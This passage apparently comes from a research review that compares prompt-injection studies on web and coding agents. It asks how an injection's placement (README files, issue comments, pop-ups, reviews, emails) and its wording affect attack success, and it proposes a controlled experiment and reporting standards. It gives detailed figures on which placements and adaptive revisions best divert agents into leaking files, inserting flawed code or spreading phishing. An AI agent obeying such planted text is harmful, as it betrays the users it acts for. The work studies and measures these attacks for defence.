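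Only one of the nine combinations worked. MUZZLE's text, placed in the field MUZZLE selected, diverted the agent in three of five runs and achieved the goal in two. WASP's template failed in all five runs with the same method of choosing the field, so a better field alone did not make it work. However, the difference between two successes in five runs and none could easily be chance.

The issue title failed because every injection was too long for it. A shorter one might have worked. The researchers included titles because a real attack, known as Clinejection, reached an AI coding tool through the title of a GitHub issue. The random choices were a weak comparison because they included buttons and links, and the malicious agent usually could not write anything there.

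### The same words in different places

Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) isolate the effect of placement much more carefully in *Where You Inject Matters*. For each attacker goal, they kept the injection's wording the same and changed only where it appeared. They tested eight agents on 30 tasks, with 24 attacker goals and 36 places for an injection. Scripts checked whether each attack succeeded.

The tasks cover coding, office software and everyday tools such as email, banking and travel booking. None uses a website clone, so the results are only indirect evidence about forums and shops.

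The study counts only runs in which the agent read the injection. An attack's overall success rate depends on two factors:

ASR = P(agent reads the injection) × P(attack succeeds, given that the agent reads it)

Attack success depends on whether the agent reads the field and whether it then follows the injection. Whether the agent reads the field seems to explain why StakeBench's attack worked less often when the agent started at the homepage. Guo and colleagues report how susceptible agents are once they have read the injection. An agent can be most susceptible to injections in fields it rarely reads. In the coding tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro was highly susceptible to injections in a project's README and TODO files, but it opened those files in fewer than 5% of runs, compared with 77% to 88% for code and data files.

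#### Results for files, reviews and messages

GPT-5.4 obeyed documentation files much more often than other files, at least for some goals:

| Where the injection was | List the project's files for the attacker | Add code with a security flaw | Copy the system's account file |
|---|---|---|---|
| README | 86% | 79% | 17% |
| TODO file | 61% | 59% | 0% |
| Code file | 19% | 11% | 2% |
| Data file | 30% | 28% | 5% |

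Averaged over seven coding goals, injections in documentation files were 2.6 times as effective as those in code and data files. For four of the goals, no placement succeeded more than 10% of the time, and for one of those four, code files were the most effective placement.

Guo and colleagues assume that the attacker can change any of these places and don't consider who has permission to. The most effective placement in the coding tests was a project's README, which an outsider could change only if a member merged the edit.

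With the everyday tools, injections against GPT-4o were most effective in web pages and least effective in emails, which are the easiest place to plant text because anyone can send one. Reviews ranked third of the seven placements. The detailed results combine web pages and reviews, with attack success of 55% to 64% depending on the type of goal, although a site's owner writes its pages and customers write the reviews.

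In the office tasks, GPT-5.4 spread a phishing notice in 23% of runs when the injection was in a comment on a GitHub pull request. It never did so when the injection was in the description of a ticket in Jira, an issue tracker. This fits MUZZLE's preference for comments, but the difference could come from the application rather than the type of field.

The order in which an agent reads these sources could also affect the results. Guo and colleagues ran one office task with the sources in all 24 possible orders, for a total of 1,440 runs. Attack success ranged from 3.5% to 6.8% depending on when the agent reached the injection, and from 1.4% in Jira to 6.9% in Slack, a workplace chat service, depending on where the injection was. The source mattered somewhat more than the timing, though all of these rates are low.

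The position within a file or message had a smaller but consistent effect. Injections at the end worked best in all three groups of tasks. The difference was clearest with the everyday tools, where GPT-4o followed 51.2% of injections at the end and 39.5% at the start. This could help an attacker who adds the newest comment to an issue. But the measurement excludes runs in which the agent never read the injected text, which could happen with the last comment in a long thread.

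#### Newer models leave less to compare

GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 followed at most 2.6% of injections in any group of tasks, so changing the placement could hardly lower their rates. With the everyday tools, GPT-4o followed 43.6% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 19.3%, while the other six agents each followed at most 0.3%. The findings about reviews and emails therefore come largely from GPT-4o, a 2024 model.

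The most effective placement also differed between the two susceptible models. GPT-4o was most vulnerable to injections in web pages, local files and reviews, while Gemini was more vulnerable to those in shared documents and calendar entries.

#### Wording against placement

Another test compared how an injection's wording and placement affected attacks on GPT-4o. The test used fixed wording from a standard template and improved wording from a model trained to write injections. The best places came from a ranking based on earlier results.

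| Wording | Placement | Success with new attacker goals | Success with new user tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template | Random | 25.6% | 38.8% |
| Template | Highest-ranked | 34.7% | 77.1% |
| Trained | Highest-ranked | 62.7% | 81.8% |

Better placement raised attack success by 9.1 percentage points with new attacker goals, and better wording added another 28.0. With new user tasks, placement added 38.3 points and wording only 4.7. These figures come from test sets of 30 and 24 cases. The table has no row for trained wording in random places, so it doesn't show whether good wording makes placement less important.

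Wording mattered more against GPT-5.4, a stronger model. Guo and colleagues' trained attacker succeeded in 33.3% of cases, while three standard templates placed in the same positions never succeeded.

They also asked GPT-5.4 to pick the best placement in advance. With the everyday tools, its first choice worked 42% of the time, compared with 53% for the fixed ranking. This is a reason to be cautious about MUZZLE, which relies on a model's ranking. In one of MUZZLE's published examples, the model scored an issue's title at 0.9 and its comments at 0.8, but none of the injections in the later test fit in a title.

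### Posts, pop-ups, notices and advertisements

*ANGLER* tests placements much more like those in the clones. It uses working imitations of nine sites, including GitHub, Facebook, Slack and Walmart, and compares four ways to put an injection on a page. Scripts check each site's final state to see whether the attack achieved its goal, and record how often the agent clicked the injection's link or button.

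| Placement | Who could normally write it | Agent clicked | Attacker's goal completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary content, such as a post or support message | Usually a registered user | 25.8% | 15.9% |
| Pop-up | The site's owner | 52.4% | 17.1% |
| Notice or banner | The site's owner | 47.0% | 17.8% |
| Advertisement | An advertiser | 34.6% | 13.9% |

Agents clicked on pop-ups about twice as often as on posts, but goal completion rates were almost the same. How much more dangerous pop-ups appear therefore depends on whether a study counts clicks or completed goals.

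The averages appear to combine all runs, so a model with more runs of one kind counts for more in the average for that kind. If each of the eight models counts equally, the completion rates are 12.8% for posts, 16.5% for pop-ups, 16.4% for notices and 12.3% for advertisements.

The ranking also depends on the model. GLM-4.6V-Flash completed the attacker's goal more often with posts (15.4%) than with pop-ups (8.4%). Claude Sonnet 4.5 was most vulnerable to notices, at 24.5%, compared with 9.8% for posts. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 did not exceed 2.3% with any of the four.

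*ANGLER* kept the agent software, the page format and the available actions the same for every model, and allowed 100 runs per site, but the wording varied. Pop-ups typically claimed that a security check was required, notices claimed that the page was out of date, and advertisements offered a shortcut. As the search went on, the attacker also chose more often the kinds of attack that seemed likely to work. The differences in the table therefore reflect wording, goals and the results of the search as well as placement.

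Adaptive search affected attack success more than placement did. It raised the average success rate from 15.2% to 20.4% across all attacks, including those in the user's own request. Success rates for the four page placements differed by only 3.9 points.

The attacker can also write to more than a single post. After the agent clicks, the page it reaches on the same site can contain a second injection. Someone who can write a forum post usually cannot add text to, say, an account settings page, so a result for posts is realistic only if the same person could have written both injections.

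### When the attacker can change everything at once

*BrowseSafe++* records the injection's position on each attacked page but doesn't report success rates by position. Those rates wouldn't isolate the effect of position, because most of the injections came from different live websites and so differ between positions.

In its adaptive attack, the attacker starts from one of these recorded injections and revises it after each failure, for up to 64 attempts. The attacker can change the injection's wording, formatting and position, but not the page, the user's task or the attack's goal. The test used 1,024 tasks and seven models.

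The original injections succeeded in 0.49% to 4.00% of tasks. After revision, the rate was 30.66% for Claude Sonnet 5, 65.23% for GPT-5.5 and between 78.81% and 95.41% for the other five models. These results are strong evidence that a persistent attacker can do far better than one who tries a single fixed text, but they do not show how much of the gain came from moving the injection.

The success rate here also depended on the definition of success. Revised attacks on GPT-5.5 succeeded 81.43% of the time when the goal was only to change the agent's answer, and 28.52% of the time when the goal required changing something in an application.

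The benchmark would allow a better test of placement because it includes a clean copy of every attacked page. Researchers could insert the same injection at several positions on a clean page and compare the results.

### A false comparison

The published results for GPT-4o make it easy to overestimate the effect of placement. Forum pop-ups in DoomArena succeeded in 97.4% of tasks, about 80 times the 1.2% end-to-end success rate in WASP, which placed injections in ordinary issues or forum posts. GPT-4o read the accessibility tree in both tests, which makes the two rates look more comparable than they are.

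The tests differ in almost every other respect:

| | DoomArena's forum pop-ups | WASP |
|---|---|---|
| Placement | A window over the page | The text of an issue or forum post |
| Sites | The forum | GitLab and the forum combined |
| Wording | Hidden text that imitates the accessibility tree | An instruction presented as part of the user's task |
| User's task | 114 varied forum tasks | Four simple tasks, such as adding a comment or upvoting |
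| Exposure | The pop-up can appear throughout the run | The agent starts on the page with the injection |
| Success | The agent visits the attacker's address | The attacker's goal is complete |

Comparing similar definitions of success narrows the gap from 96.2 percentage points to 65.3. Visiting an attacker's address is closer to WASP's intermediate measure, on which GPT-4o scored 32.1%.

The remaining 65.3 points could come from any of the other differences. Task length alone can have a large effect. In the coding tests by Guo and colleagues, attacks succeeded 23.8% of the time on short tasks and 10.7% on long ones.

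### An experiment that would isolate placement

A fair test would move one injection between fields and change nothing else. For example, researchers could use a public project in the GitLab clone and ask the agent to summarise an issue and its comments, which would give it a reason to read every field being compared.

In every run, the attacker would open the issue and post its first and last comments. The injection would go in the description or one of those two comments, with harmless text of the same length in the other two places. This keeps the author, the page and the amount of text the same. Otherwise, moving the injection from the description to a comment could also mean that it was no longer written by the person who opened the issue.

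The injection would have to be short enough for every field, and the researchers would submit it through the site's own forms. They would also need to test several wordings in all three fields, because a field that suits one wording may not suit another.

The number of runs matters as well. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ at the usual 5% significance level, each field needs roughly

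*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

runs. Distinguishing 20% from 30% takes about 290 runs per field, and distinguishing 20% from 50% takes about 36. Repeated runs with the same wording are not fully independent, so the real numbers would be higher. Tests with five or ten runs can reveal only very large differences.

The researchers should log the model's input to confirm that each injection reached it. They could then repeat the test with the agent starting at the project's main page and a broader request, such as summarising recent problems. The first test would show how persuasive each field is, and the second would show how often an agent reaches it.

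Comparing an injection in a comment with one in a pop-up also needs control runs with a harmless pop-up of the same size, to separate the effect of the injection from the effect of covering the page.

### What to report about each field

A study does not need to run this experiment for its results to be useful, but readers need enough detail to see what the attacker could do. This example shows a suitable record for one field, with invented details and results:

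| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Field and position | Last comment on an open issue in a public project |
| Imitated site, and when the researchers checked its rules | GitLab.com, December 1, 2026 |
| Who can write there, and the cost | Anyone with an account, for free |
| How the researchers planted the injection | Through the comment form, from a new account |
| Assumptions about moderation | No approval needed, and nobody removes the comment before the agent arrives |
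| What the attacker knows | The agent handles issues, but its exact request is unknown |
| User's task and starting page | Summarise recent problems, starting at the project's main page |
| Search for the attack | Three fields and ten wordings tried |
| Injection reached the model | 240 of 300 runs |
| Agent diverted | 36 of 300 runs |
| Attacker's goal completed | 12 of 300 runs |

Readers can calculate from the counts that the attack succeeded in 4% of all runs (12 of 300) and in 5% of the runs where the model received the injection (12 of 240).

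Studies should report attack success rates separately for each field, especially when different people could write in them. *ANGLER* reports an overall rate of 20.4%, but this includes attacks written into the user's own request, which succeeded 31.5% of the time, so it overstates what an outsider achieved in those tests.

An automated search is more likely to succeed the more fields it tries. If each field gives an independent 5% chance of success, an attacker who tries ten fields has about a 40% chance that at least one works (1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40). A study would report 40% if it recorded only whether the search succeeded, and 5% if it averaged the results for each field. Both figures could be accurate, but the 40% figure is realistic only if an attacker could make ten attempts on the live site without anyone removing the injections or blocking the account.
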